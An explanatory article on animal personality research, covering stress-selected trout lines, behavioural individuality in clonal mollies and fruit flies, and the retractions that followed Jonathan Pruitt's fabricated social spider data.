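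Other tests of the lines gave mixed results. Schjolden and colleagues put 20 third-generation fish from each line through four behavioural tests at Windermere. In their home tanks, the lines reacted alike to a new object, but the high-cortisol fish attacked a smaller intruder more often, although the theory predicts they should be less aggressive. In an unfamiliar aquarium, the low-cortisol fish swam further in the first two minutes, 563 centimetres compared with 312. When the researchers opened a cage in an artificial stream, the low-cortisol fish took longer to leave the cage, about 26 minutes on average compared with 15.

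Biologists often interpret a quick exit from a refuge as boldness, which would make the high-cortisol fish the bold ones. Schjolden and colleagues instead suggest that the low-cortisol fish stayed inside because proactive animals are less flexible. If the theory can explain both a quick exit and a slow one, the cage test does little to support it. Schjolden and colleagues also point out that the lines differed in unfamiliar places but not at home, as some selectively bred mice do. This pattern would be more convincing if researchers had designed a new experiment to test it.

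### What selection adds to repeatability

The trout experiments show more than that individual behaviour is repeatable. Researchers chose a physiological measure in advance, bred fish on it for one or two generations, and then tested behaviour. The cortisol levels of the parents and grandparents predicted which young fish would win fights. A passing mood or a better spot in the lake is unlikely to explain this result. The bred lines also give researchers a possible mechanism to investigate, and some critics require a mechanism before they will call repeatable behaviour personality.

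Pottinger and Carrick were cautious about the mechanism. Cortisol might itself affect how a fish fights. Something else, such as the brain's serotonin system, might control both. Or breeding for the stress response might have changed fighting by accident.

There was some evidence against a direct effect of cortisol. In four pairs, fish from the high-cortisol family with the weakest cortisol response faced low-cortisol fish from families with similar or weaker responses, and they lost every time. Brain chemistry plausibly plays a role. Moreira and colleagues report from earlier work that stress raised serotonin and dopamine in the brain stem of high-cortisol trout but not low-cortisol trout.

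The link between low cortisol and winning fights could plausibly be an accident, because each line had few ancestors. For the second generation, Pottinger and Carrick picked the most divergent families and then chose 15 males and 15 females per line. The founders of the low line may by chance have carried genes for fighting ability that have nothing to do with cortisol. In that case nearly all their descendants would tend to win, however many pairs the researchers tested.

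Even if cortisol and fighting were unrelated, the low-cortisol line would have a 50% chance of being the better fighters. The 43 wins are overwhelming evidence that these two lines differ, but they are closer to a single observation of whether low cortisol and dominance go together in trout. Breeding several independent pairs of lines would provide more observations.

In an earlier experiment on young rainbow trout that had not been selectively bred, Schjolden's team found that the cortisol response was consistent, and that behaviour was consistent over time and across situations. But they found no association between the two.

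### The move to Norway

In the summer of 2005, researchers sent 150 adult third-generation trout from each line by lorry from Windermere to a research station near Oslo. The fish went without food for five days before the two-day journey and throughout it. *Behavioral plasticity in rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) with divergent coping styles* (Ruiz-Gomez, Kittilsen and colleagues, 2008) reports tests of some of these fish on arrival and others a year later, as well as tests of fish that had stayed behind and the offspring of those that had moved.

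In Norway, each fish spent a week alone, and the researchers scored its feeding daily from 0 (no response to food) to 3 (swims from pellet to pellet and eats them all). They then removed the partition between a high-cortisol and a low-cortisol fish of the same weight and recorded which became dominant.

| Fish tested | Fights won by the low-cortisol line | Line that fed sooner | Cortisol after stress, low line | Cortisol after stress, high line |
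|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at Windermere | 12 of 16 | Not tested | 58 | 153 |
| Just after the move | 4 of 19 | High-cortisol | 61 | 128 |
| A year after the move | 5 of 11 | High-cortisol | No figure given | No figure given |
| Offspring of moved fish | 15 of 15 | No clear difference | 37 | 70 |

Cortisol is in nanograms per millilitre. The stress test lasted two hours at Windermere and half an hour in Norway, so these figures are best compared within a row.

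After the journey, the high-cortisol fish won most of the fights and fed sooner, but they still had about twice as much cortisol after stress as the low-cortisol fish. Under the theory of coping styles, behaviour and hormones should have changed together or not at all.

The number of fights was small. Two equally matched lines would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 4 about 2% of the time. But chance would produce a contrast as large as the one between the fish that stayed and the fish that moved only about 0.2% of the time. The reversal in feeding is less certain, because nobody tested the feeding of the fish that stayed at Windermere, so the comparison is with the adult females that Øverli's team had tested two generations earlier.

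Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues think hunger may be the reason. The high-cortisol fish lost about 12% of their weight during the move, compared with about 6% for the low-cortisol fish. Hungry animals often take more risks and fight harder for food. The few high-cortisol fish that were beaten in their fights had also lost less weight than the winners. If this is right, a strong stress response that makes a fish timid in one situation can also make it bold in another by using up its reserves.

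Hunger does not easily explain why the high-cortisol fish still fed sooner a year later, when both lines had been growing at similar rates. The researchers suggest that the fish may have carried a lasting metabolic "debt", but they did not measure one. Starving fish of both lines without moving them would help separate the effects of hunger and the journey.

Among the offspring, which had not made the journey, the low-cortisol fish won every fight. Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues conclude that genes largely determine social rank early in life and that experience can change it later. Because the experiment compared the averages of two lines, it could not show whether individual adults kept their rank order within each line after the move.

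### Style and strength as separate dimensions

Koolhaas, de Boer and colleagues (2010), in *Neuroendocrinology of coping styles*, proposed a revision of the theory that can accommodate the trout, although they based it on rats and mice. In their account, individuals vary along at least two independent dimensions, coping style (the kind of response an animal makes) and stress reactivity (how strong the response is). Whether an animal tends to fight or to freeze, its rise in cortisol may be large or small.

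In these terms, Pottinger and Carrick bred their trout for reactivity. The journey then changed how the fish behaved but not their reactivity, which is possible if the two dimensions are independent.

However, if stress reactivity is independent of coping style, breeding trout for their cortisol response should not have produced an aggressive line. The link might have arisen by chance because each line had few founders, or the two dimensions might be partly connected in trout. Hunger could explain the reversal without a second dimension.

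The two-dimensional theory is also harder to test than the original. An aggressive fish with low cortisol fits both versions, while one with high cortisol fits only the later version. Researchers can still test whether the dimensions are independent by measuring both hormones and behaviour several times in many unselected fish. If the dimensions are independent, a fish's average cortisol response should be a poor predictor of its usual behaviour.

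### Coping styles in other fish

*Trait sensitivity to stress and cognitive bias processes in fish* (2024), a review, finds few fish studies that repeatedly measured both hormones and behaviour. Some of these gave inconsistent results, and in others the results depended on the context. The review also notes that deciding where a fish belongs on the two dimensions can be subjective. Some recent work suggests that fish fall into more than two behavioural groups, and that the groups vary with sex, strain and social setting. These findings fit the weak links between physiological state and behaviour that biologists find across species.

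Zebrafish provide the best support for the original theory. Researchers caught wild zebrafish in India and bred them for their behaviour under stress, whereas the trout were bred for their hormone response. Wong, French and Russ (2019), in *Differences in stress reactivity between zebrafish with alternative stress coping styles*, found higher cortisol in the line bred for reactive behaviour, as the theory predicts. By the time of *Differential Adenosine Signaling and Effects of Acute Caffeine Exposure* (2026), the lines had reached 14 generations, and researchers had also found differences between them in learning and memory. Because hormones and behaviour go together in this independent pair of lines too, the link in the trout is less likely to be an accident, although two pairs are still a small sample.

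Some studies apply the terms for coping styles to behaviour alone. In *Individual phenotypic variability in the behaviour of an aggregative riverine fish*, Amat-Trigo, Andreou and colleagues (2024) tested how European barbel, a river fish that gathers in groups, left a shelter, responded to their own reflection and looked for food. Each fish went through all three tests three times, and the time it took to leave the shelter was among the most repeatable measures. The researchers place the fish on a scale from reactive to proactive, but tests of this kind can show only that behaviour is consistent, not that a barbel slow to leave its shelter also has a strong cortisol response.

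*Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* (2026), another review, describes coping styles as stable across situations and throughout life. The trout sent to Norway are a clear exception, at least in their behaviour.

The distinction between hormones and behaviour matters to fish farmers. Pottinger and Carrick found that low-cortisol trout outgrew high-cortisol trout when the two lines lived together, but not when they were kept apart. The low-cortisol fish probably grew faster in mixed tanks because they won the fights over food, an advantage they would lose in a tank stocked entirely with their own line.

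## Genetically identical fish and flies that behave differently

Pottinger and Carrick produced two kinds of trout by selecting among fish with different genes. But researchers have also found differences in behaviour among animals with the same genes and the same upbringing, in tests on a fish that produces clones and on inbred fruit flies. Biologists usually explain lasting differences in behaviour by genes, surroundings or both. If nothing else mattered, these animals would behave alike, and their repeatability would be close to zero.

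### Raising clones alone and in company

The Amazon molly (*Poecilia formosa*) is a small freshwater fish descended from a cross between two other molly species. All Amazon mollies are female. A female has to mate with a male of a related species, because sperm triggers the development of her eggs, but her young inherit none of his genes. They are genetically identical to her and to one another. They need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day of birth.

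Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested whether such fish become alike if they grow up alone. All the mothers were sisters from a single brood. The researchers took 12 young from each of their broods and put four in each of three tanks. In the first tank, sponge partitions separated the fish from birth, letting water and smells through but blocking sight and touch. In the other two, the fish lived together for seven or 28 days before the partitions went in.

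At seven weeks, each fish took the same test four times, once every other day. The researchers released it in the middle of a bare, round tank and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Repeatability was 0.35 in the fish isolated from birth, 0.35 in those with a week of company and 0.29 in those with four weeks. So clones that had never met another fish differed about as consistently as animals in an average study of behaviour. The amount of variation was also close to what the team had seen in the Atlantic molly, a parent species that reproduces sexually.

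The team had expected company to have an effect, because young fish that live together form hierarchies. They found none, but the margins of error run from about 0.1 to above 0.5 in every group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The statistical analysis also accounted for the mother but not the tank. If a tank had a lasting effect on its four fish, the analysis would have counted this as a difference between individuals.

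Commenters on the website PubPeer later alerted the team to a problem with the data. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced it to body sizes matched to the wrong fish. With the correct sizes, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results did not change.

### Following fish from birth

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) studied when the differences begin in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*. They moved newborn mollies into separate compartments and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. They started with 40 fish and obtained complete records for 26, from eight mothers.

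The fish already differed on the first day, when the repeatability of their hourly swimming speed over 11 hours was 0.65. The gloomy octopuses were also consistent within a day but not from one test day to the next, whereas mollies that swam fast in their first week still tended to swim fast in their tenth. The differences between the fish grew gradually over the ten weeks, and as the weeks passed, a fish's behaviour better predicted how it would behave several weeks later. Body size and growth explained almost none of this.

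Something before birth therefore seems to make the fish behave differently. The differences could also arise in the first hours of life. Mollies usually give birth around dawn, and the caretakers moved the young the same morning, so the fish had a little time to have different experiences before the move.

A larger experiment complicates this account. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clonal mollies from 13 mothers for their first 28 days. Some of the fish shared water with a predatory cichlid through a filter system. Twice a week the researchers fed the cichlid a small molly of another species, so the water smelled of both a predator and injured prey. The exposed fish swam more slowly and spent more time near a refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did.

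Siblings had low repeatability at first. For swimming speed it stayed below 0.2 for about three weeks, while for refuge use it rose above 0.5 by the end. Speed depended mostly on which mother a fish came from:

| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Refuge use |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between mothers' offspring | 66% | 2% |
| Differences between siblings | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within each fish | 28% | 71% |

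The mothers all belonged to one clone, and a mother's swimming speed did not predict that of her young. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that mothers differed in the resources or hormones they passed to their eggs, or in chemical marks on their DNA. But the young of one mother also shared a breeding tank, and this analysis cannot separate the tank's effect from the mother's.

These figures may explain the high repeatability in the 2022 experiment. Differences between the offspring of different mothers and differences between siblings together account for 72% of the variation in speed, so a researcher who ignored mothers would calculate a repeatability of about 0.72. Laskowski and colleagues looked for an effect of mothers and found none, but with about three fish per mother, they could not separate family differences from sibling differences well. Some of the individuality they reported in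 swimming speed may have been differences between families of clones.

Gallagher's team concludes that individuality begins before birth. The effect of mothers on their offspring's speed supports this, but the evidence from refuge use is weaker. Siblings differed little in refuge use at first, and chance events after birth could have made their behavior diverge equally with or without a predator.

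### Left-turning and right-turning flies

With fruit flies, researchers can test far more individuals and manipulate particular nerve cells. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, built a system that records hundreds of flies at once. Each fly walks alone for two hours in a small, evenly lit, Y-shaped maze, turning left or right every time it passes through the centre.

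In every strain the flies turned right about half the time on average, but many individuals did not. In one common laboratory strain, 23.5% of the flies turned right either more than 70% or less than 30% of the time. Suppose instead that every fly turned at random and made 400 turns. The standard deviation of the proportion of right turns would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A fly that turned right 70% of the time would be eight standard deviations from the average. Chance would almost never produce even one such fly among the more than 25,000 that the team tested.

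When Buchanan and colleagues retested flies in a different maze, the correlation between the two scores was 0.81 after one day and 0.57 after four weeks. Flies without a sense of smell varied just as much, so the flies were not following scent trails. Uneven legs did not explain the bias either, since only one of 28 measures of leg asymmetry was related to turning, and only weakly.

The researchers also bred from strongly biased flies. The offspring of right-turners were no more likely to turn right than other flies, and the estimated heritability was −0.03, effectively zero.

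Genes affect how much flies of the same line differ in their tendency to turn left or right. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, tested an average of 110 females from each of 159 inbred lines. No line favored left or right overall, but some had many strongly biased flies and others had few. Crossing two highly variable lines produced highly variable offspring, and crossing two uniform lines produced uniform offspring. A fly therefore inherits its chance of having a strong bias, but not the direction of that bias.

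The gene *Ten-a*, which helps nerve cells connect with one another, affects this chance. Reducing its activity produced more strongly biased flies, especially when Ayroles and colleagues did so midway through the pupal stage. The central complex, a part of the brain that helps control walking, forms at that time. Silencing certain cells in the central complex of adult flies also increased the variation.

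Upbringing can have a similar effect. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* (2023), male flies that grew up with spiders still turned right about half the time on average, but individual flies typically differed from that average by 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for flies raised without spiders. Predator cues did not increase the differences between mollies.

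### How an accident of wiring becomes a habit

The turning experiments point to a region of the brain and a stage of development, but don't show what makes a particular fly turn left. For another behaviour, Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, found a physical difference between individuals. They put each fly alone on a platform between two black stripes that it could see but not reach. Flies walk back and forth between the stripes, some keeping to a narrow path and others wandering widely, and each walks in much the same way when tested again days later. As with turning, selective breeding did not change the behaviour.

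The difference begins while the brain is forming. Each side of the brain grows a group of cells called dorsal cluster neurons. Each cell sends a long fibre to the other side, where it ends in one of two visual areas, the lobula or the medulla. Through chemical signals, a cell that gets slightly ahead towards one target pushes its neighbours towards the other. Genes specify how the cells interact but not which cell gets ahead, so a tiny random fluctuation can grow into a lasting difference.

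As a result, the number of fibres that reach the medulla varies from fly to fly, and between the left and right sides of the same brain. This pattern stays the same once the fly is an adult, so signals pass through the same uneven circuit every time it looks at a stripe. Flies with more uneven wiring walk straighter paths. The behaviour resembles a habit, but the fly doesn't have to learn or remember anything to repeat it.

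In 103 flies, the correlation between unevenness in the medulla and the width of the path was −0.67, which means that wiring accounted for about 45% of the variation in path width. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Linneweber and colleagues compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 features of anatomy, and the strongest of so many correlations tends to be partly due to chance. But they also tested the link experimentally. When they silenced the neurons, the link between anatomy and behaviour disappeared, and when they made the wiring more uneven, the flies oriented better. These experiments provide much stronger evidence of a cause than most research on animal personality does.

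Researchers have since looked for similar links in other senses. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (2025) reports that activity in the first stages of a fly's smell circuit predicts which of two odours the fly will prefer.

### What the experiments can rule out

Developmental chance is best supported for the dorsal cluster neurons in flies, because researchers know both the wiring that varies and the process that makes it vary. Even there, a slight difference in temperature could affect the outcome between two cells. In mollies, chance is a candidate mainly because the experimenters removed so many other causes. They have not found a difference in the fish's brains that would explain why they behave differently.

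**Small differences in surroundings** are impossible to eliminate. In the 2017 experiment, each molly received both live brine shrimp and flakes, and some fish may have eaten more of one food than others did. In the 2022 experiment, all the compartments shared filtered water, which made differences in smell less likely. The flies kept their bias in a different maze, so a persistent effect of one particular maze can't explain it. A small event earlier in life still could, although a pupa has few opportunities for different experiences because it neither walks nor feeds.

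**Feedback from early experience** could enlarge a difference that began by accident. An active fish might find more food and so have more energy to be active. This kind of loop is important in some evolutionary models of personality, and the widening differences between mollies fit it. But the fish did not grow at consistently different rates, which is some evidence against a loop that works through food. Researchers could test for such a loop by giving slow and fast fish the same extra energy and seeing whether the gap still widened.

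Learning is another form of feedback. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* by testing flies from 90 genetic backgrounds in Y-shaped mazes with one green arm and two blue ones. They trained half the flies with a mild shock whenever the flies were in the green arm, and never shocked the rest. A trained fly that happened to start in the green arm received a shock at once, but one that started in a blue arm received none until it entered the green arm. The starting position still affected the trained flies' behaviour many choices later, whereas its effect on the untrained flies soon faded.

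Manna and colleagues then simulated flies on a computer, leaving out one possible influence at a time. Leaving out the differences between flies that existed before the test worsened the match with real behaviour much more than leaving out learning did. Learning therefore adds to individuality, but on this evidence it adds less than a fly's earlier life does. The researchers could not fully rule out that some flies were also more sensitive to shocks.

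The test lasted only about 20 minutes. In the commentary *How experience shapes individuality*, Hassan (2026) defines behavioural individuality as a pattern that persists over time, and asks how long the effect of learning lasts. Until researchers retest the flies, it is too early to say that learning gave them lasting traits.

**Epigenetic marks** are chemical changes, such as small molecules attached to DNA, that affect how cells use genes without altering the genetic sequence. A mother might pass them on, or they might arise in each animal separately. None of the three molly experiments measured them. The breeding experiments make it unlikely that flies inherit a turning direction through such marks, but a mark that formed in one fly and was not passed on could still affect that fly's turning. A brief event may have a lasting effect through epigenetic marks, so they are not a true alternative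 to chance or surroundings as an explanation.

Small genetic differences are also possible, since mutations can arise within a clone and inbred flies are not perfectly identical. But they are a poor explanation for turning bias. If they were important, breeding from biased flies would probably have changed the average bias, and it did not.

### Individuality or personality

Turning bias is more repeatable than most behaviour that biologists call personality. A fly's preferred direction in the maze is also related to the direction in which it circles an open arena. Turning bias therefore arguably meets all three of Kaiser and Müller's criteria: individuals differ, the difference lasts, and it holds in more than one context.

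Even so, "individuality" is a better word than "personality" for a fly's turning bias. People also tend to veer left or right when they walk, and few would call this part of their personality. The fly's bias is also narrow. It is unrelated to which wing the fly folds on top, another left–right preference that lasts for days, and it is little help in predicting how the fly will deal with food, danger or other flies.

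Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, use "individuality" for consistent differences in behaviour and "personality" when several traits are involved. They tested 400 flies in a round arena and a Y-maze, at two temperatures, and in light and darkness. Flies that walked fast at one temperature usually walked fast at the other, and the same was true of light and darkness, with correlations of about 0.8. Between the round arena and the Y-maze, the correlation was only 0.09. The tendency to stay near the wall, which the researchers interpret as anxiety, showed a similar pattern, with correlations of about 0.7 across temperature and light but 0.03 between the arena and the maze.

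The low correlations between arenas may be partly due to how behavior was measured. In a narrow corridor a fly is always close to a wall, so its position may have little to do with avoiding open space. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some measures also failed to carry over between two open arenas that showed the flies the same stripes. The share of time flies spent walking carried over better, with correlations of at least 0.26 across every change Mathejczyk and colleagues made in the main experiment.

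General activity is therefore a more plausible personality trait than turning bias, in mollies as well as flies. In the mollies, lasting differences in swimming speed were mainly between the offspring of different mothers, while those in refuge use were mainly between siblings. The two sets of differences probably have separate causes, so measuring only one behavior is not enough, and treating both as signs of a single trait, such as boldness, would conflate them.

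## Social spiders and the fabricated data

In the molly experiments, up to four weeks of company had no measurable effect on how consistently the fish behaved. But a month may be too short, and mollies in a tank have little to do together. Social spiders spend their whole lives in one colony and cooperate to catch prey and raise young. This makes them good animals for testing whether company makes individuals more distinct and whether groups divide work by personality.

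In the 2010s, many biologists thought that the behavioural ecologist Jonathan Pruitt had found both effects. He worked mainly on the genus *Stegodyphus*, including the African species *S. dumicola* and the Indian *S. sarasinorum*. Leading journals published papers based on his data. McMaster University in Canada, where he held a research chair, later concluded that he had fabricated or falsified material in eight of those papers.

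### Colonies without castes

In an ant colony, a worker's size and build often help determine its job. Social spiders have no physically distinct castes and no obvious ranks, as Parthasarathy and colleagues point out. Something else must determine which spiders rush at an insect in the web and which stay with the young. It could be personality, or it could be whatever a spider needs that day, such as food. In the second case, no spider would have a lasting role.

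The spiders are also easy to work with. Researchers can take a colony apart, mark each spider with paint, test it, and then assemble new colonies from any mix of individuals, which would be very hard to do with a troop of monkeys.

These advantages attracted Kate Laskowski, who later led the experiment that followed clonal mollies from birth. In 2012 she was finishing a doctorate on individual differences and was interested in the social niche hypothesis, which holds that repeated encounters with the same companions push animals into separate roles and so make each animal's behavior more consistent. Her sticklebacks had not behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but their groups change constantly, and she thought a species with stable groups would be a better test. In her blog post *What to do when you don't trust your data anymore*, which she began in January 2020, Laskowski describes approaching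 Pruitt at a conference in Sweden. They planned the experiment together, and Pruitt's laboratory was to test the spiders.

### What the papers claimed

Eight months later, Pruitt sent her a spreadsheet. Some spiders had stayed with their original companions, while others had spent one, two, three or four weeks in new groups. Each spider had then gone through five boldness tests. Repeatability was high in the undisturbed colonies, low in groups that had been together for only a week or two, and high again in those together for at least three weeks. This was almost exactly what the hypothesis predicted. *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* published the result in 2014 and has since retracted it.

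Two more papers on social niches followed, and journals have retracted both. The 2014 paper reported that repeated interactions increased individual differences in boldness in *S. dumicola*. The 2016 paper reported that spiders and their colonies performed worse when researchers broke up the groups.

Other papers concerned the division of labour. *Individual personalities shape task differentiation in a social spider* (Grinsted, Pruitt and colleagues, 2013) reported that some *S. sarasinorum* took part in attacks on prey more than others, and that personality helped to explain which ones. This paper has been retracted. *Animal Behaviour* announced the retraction of a 2015 paper that linked personality and body form to the tasks of *S. dumicola* in *Retraction notice to “Personality and morphology shape task participation”* (Wright, Keiser and Pruitt, 2023).

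Pruitt and his colleagues made a similar claim about *Anelosimus studiosus*, a spider from Tennessee that sometimes lives in groups. They classed spiders as docile or aggressive by how much space each one demanded from its companions. According to the Pitt Chronicle's *Spider Personality Test*, they concluded that personality, not size or build, determined whether a spider looked after the young or hunted.

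The most ambitious claim concerned whether natural selection can shape the traits of whole groups as well as individuals, which biologists have long disputed. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Pruitt and Charles Goodnight reported that colonies at each site had the mixture of docile and aggressive spiders that survived best there. Colonies that the researchers had moved elsewhere kept producing the mixture suited to their old home, even when this doomed them, according to Pruitt in a University of Vermont announcement. *Questioning evidence of group selection in spiders*, a 2015 critique in the same journal, argued that the data were unreliable and fitted selection on individuals equally well.

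Doubts about Pruitt's data go back further than that. Lena Grinsted, first author on the retracted 2013 paper, had worked with Pruitt in India as a doctoral student. She told the Canadian magazine The Walrus that Pruitt went to his room and came back a few days later with a data set. In his analysis almost everything was highly significant, but her analysis gave different results. She warned colleagues to treat his findings with caution, and some thought she was overstepping.

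### How the duplicates came to light

Most of these claims are based on a version of the air-puff test of boldness. *The legacy effects of keystone individuals on collective behaviour* describes a procedure in which the experimenter stops timing after ten minutes, so no spider can score more than 600 seconds.

In 2019 a young researcher from outside Pruitt's laboratory noticed something odd about the data for the 2016 paper and told Tom Tregenza, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Exeter. Pennisi (2020) reports in *Spider biologist denies suspicions of widespread data fraud* that Tregenza recruited Niels Dingemanse of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and two others. They simulated the experiment to see whether real spiders could have produced such numbers, and found that the data contained far too many repeated values. Dingemanse then contacted Laskowski.

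Laskowski expected many scores of 600, because that was the maximum. But many of the other scores were also identical, even though they were recorded to the hundredth of a second. For example, four spiders had each recovered after 24.56 seconds. Pruitt said that he had tested the spiders in blocks, watching several at once, and had given the same score to spiders that moved at about the same time. Laskowski thought this sloppy but was relieved to have an explanation, and Pruitt drafted a correction.

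She then checked the explanation against the original spreadsheet. Each spider had one row, with five scores before the regrouping and five after it. If Pruitt had watched spiders in blocks, matching scores should appear in the same column, because spiders watched together would be in the same trial. Instead, in many rows the last two scores before the regrouping were the same as the first two after it, so a spider had apparently repeated its own times, to the hundredth of a second, some five weeks later. Other pairs of scores were nearly identical except for an extra digit at the front, such as 77.65 and 477.56.

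Whole sequences of scores also recurred in different places. Only 944 of the 3,480 observations were unique, so removing every duplicated value removed 73% of the data. Laskowski does not say how many of the duplicates were scores of 600, which could legitimately repeat, so the percentage alone may exaggerate the problem, and the repeated sequences are stronger evidence.

A rough calculation shows why. If the scores other than 600 were independent of one another and spread evenly over 100 seconds, there would be 10,000 possible values. In a data set of this size, about 29% of those scores would then match at least one other by chance. But the probability that one run of four scores matches another, in order, would be 1 in 10,000⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶. With ten scores each, 348 spiders have 2,436 runs of four, which make about three million pairs. The probability of even one match among those pairs is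 therefore about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than one in a billion. Real scores are not spread so evenly, but unevenness could not plausibly raise that probability enough for chance to explain the repeated runs.

Copying scores can also make animals look more consistent than they are. If two of a spider's scores are copies of two earlier ones, the copied pairs do not differ, so within-individual variance falls and repeatability rises.

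Laskowski and her co-author Pierre-Olivier Montiglio decided they could not correct data they did not understand, and asked *The American Naturalist* to retract the paper. Pruitt agreed that the repeated sequences made it unreliable.

### The second sheet

Laskowski then found duplicated sequences in the data for the 2014 paper too. She clicked on the spreadsheet's second sheet, expecting to use it for notes, but it already contained the regrouped spiders' scores with rows and columns swapped. This layout let her see whole blocks of repeated numbers, and one line appeared three times. Pruitt replied that it was "an interesting question" why the sheet existed.

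Most of the duplicates were in the groups that had been together for three or four weeks, whose high repeatability had supported the social niche hypothesis. When Laskowski removed the duplicates, repeatability was low in all the regrouped colonies, however long they had been together, and the main result disappeared.

Social niches may still exist despite this. Removing the duplicates probably left few scores in the groups that mattered most, and the remaining scores came from the same unreliable source. Laskowski still likes the hypothesis and has asked other researchers to repeat the test.

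In the third paper's data, she found duplicated sequences only after swapping the rows and columns to match the hidden sheet. *Biology Letters* retracted the paper in February 2020.

People have asked why she did not notice the problem when she first received the data. She had made the usual plots to check the distribution of scores and look for extreme values, but they looked normal because copying plausible scores hardly changes their distribution. She had also saved the data in a format that keeps only the first sheet of a spreadsheet. She now checks every new data set for duplicated values and sequences.

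### McMaster's findings

McMaster hired William Kaplan, a retired academic and labour arbitrator, to investigate. He interviewed Pruitt eight times and also spoke to 13 other people, according to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds*. The university put Pruitt on leave in November 2021, and Pruitt resigned in July 2022 after a confidential settlement. In May 2023 the university published its *Research Integrity* summary, which reports that a hearings committee found fabrication, falsification and inadequate record-keeping in all eight papers. The committee applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

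For the three papers with Laskowski, the committee rejected Pruitt's explanations and accepted that no statistical or biological process could account for the duplicates. It also found fabrication in the accounts of whether spiders were collected, which spiders were used, and whether the tests took place.

Two of the other papers were from 2013, one on task division and the other on how individuals' personalities relate to their colony's. The committee found that the same boldness scores appeared in both data sets more often than chance or biology could explain.

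In another pair of papers, values from a study of a spider species that lives as a guest in other spiders' webs reappeared years later in a study of "keystone" individuals in a different species. Keystone individuals are single animals thought to have a large effect on their group. Pruitt offered a hypothesis about how the data had moved, but the committee found it did not make sense.

The committee concluded that Pruitt had never carried out the experiments behind the *Nature* paper's "additional results". Fourteen months was too short for the work, and the timeline did not fit the spiders' annual life cycle. Pruitt had no record of a method for making the spiders mature and mate faster, and investigators found none in the literature.

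By August 2026, journals had retracted 19 of Pruitt's papers, attached expressions of concern to 13 others and corrected four. A retraction marks a paper as unreliable, whether or not an investigator has found fraud in it, and McMaster's published findings cover only eight papers. Pruitt's doctoral dissertation, on sociality in *Anelosimus studiosus*, has also been withdrawn. A University of Tennessee spokesperson declined to tell Retraction Watch (2021) why, citing the privacy of student records.

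### Pruitt's account

Pruitt has always denied duplicating data intentionally. In January 2020 he told Pennisi that the problems were mistakes in data management. At that point even Dingemanse, who had helped to expose the duplicates, said there was no hard evidence of fabrication. Daniel Bolnick, the editor of *The American Naturalist*, thought the problems were too extensive to be accidents.

Pruitt later hired a lawyer, who accused Bolnick of spreading misinformation and demanded that the journal stop acting on Pruitt's papers. Co-authors received letters too, and some became reluctant to take part in retractions. Bolnick paused his investigation for several months. In 2021, other co-authors had a paper on food shortage in spiders retracted because of anomalies in the raw data. Pruitt did not agree to the retraction.

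After McMaster published its findings, Pruitt apologised for the harm that "data irregularities" had caused, in a blog post quoted at length by the news agency SWNS. He did not fault the committee, because he had been unable to explain how the copying could have happened repeatedly. But he wrote that only about 2% of the total data was contaminated and that removing it did not change the results. He argued that if he had copied data on purpose, he would have done so to change the results. He also insisted that there were "two sides to this story", according to The Walrus.

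The 2% may refer to all the data from a career of more than 170 papers, in which case it could be compatible with the much larger figure for the 2016 paper. The claim that the results did not change is wrong for at least one paper, because the main finding of the 2014 experiment disappeared without the duplicates. The defence also does not address the committee's objection to the *Nature* paper, which was that the additional experiments had never taken place.

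### Boldness over three days

Other researchers, including some of Pruitt's former collaborators, have since tested whether social spiders have personalities. The spiders differ consistently from one another over short periods. In the 2026 air-puff experiment on *S. sarasinorum*, repeatability over three days was between 0.30 and 0.40 in every group.

The estimates are imprecise. Parthasarathy and colleagues had about 45 spiders in each combination of treatments, and the margins of error run from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Among undisturbed spiders, repeatability was 0.08 higher in the starved animals than in the fed ones, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.27. The experiment gives no sign that hunger affects consistency, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

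The way they calculated repeatability also limits what can be concluded from it. They sorted the times into 100-second classes and estimated an underlying boldness for each spider, with the within-individual variance fixed at 1. An R of 0.40 then corresponds to an among-individual variance of about 0.67, because 0.67 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.40. If hunger made individual spiders more erratic, this would appear in the analysis as a smaller difference between spiders, and the two could not be separated. The analysis also had no separate term for the nine colonies the spiders came from, so lasting differences between colonies would count as differences between individuals, much as differences between mothers may have done in the mollies.

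Neither hunger nor prodding changed the average score. If hunger had raised it, a spider that was hungry all week could have looked like one with a bold personality. Researchers usually interpret huddling as playing dead in front of birds, which may notice prey by its movement. If so, there is no obvious reason for it to depend on when the spider last ate. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that boldness may instead depend on a bodily state that changes slowly, such as metabolic rate, but they did not measure one.

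### Consistency that fades

Three days is a small part of a spider's life. Young *S. sarasinorum* behaved consistently over 51 days in tests of boldness and aggression, but repeatability declined over longer periods.

In *The spiders that lost their personalities*, Grinsted, Royauté and colleagues (2025), including Dingemanse, followed *S. dumicola* for longer. They tested spiders from 28 colonies every two weeks, nine times over four months. They measured boldness and the tendency to flee in lone spiders, and the time taken to capture prey in groups.

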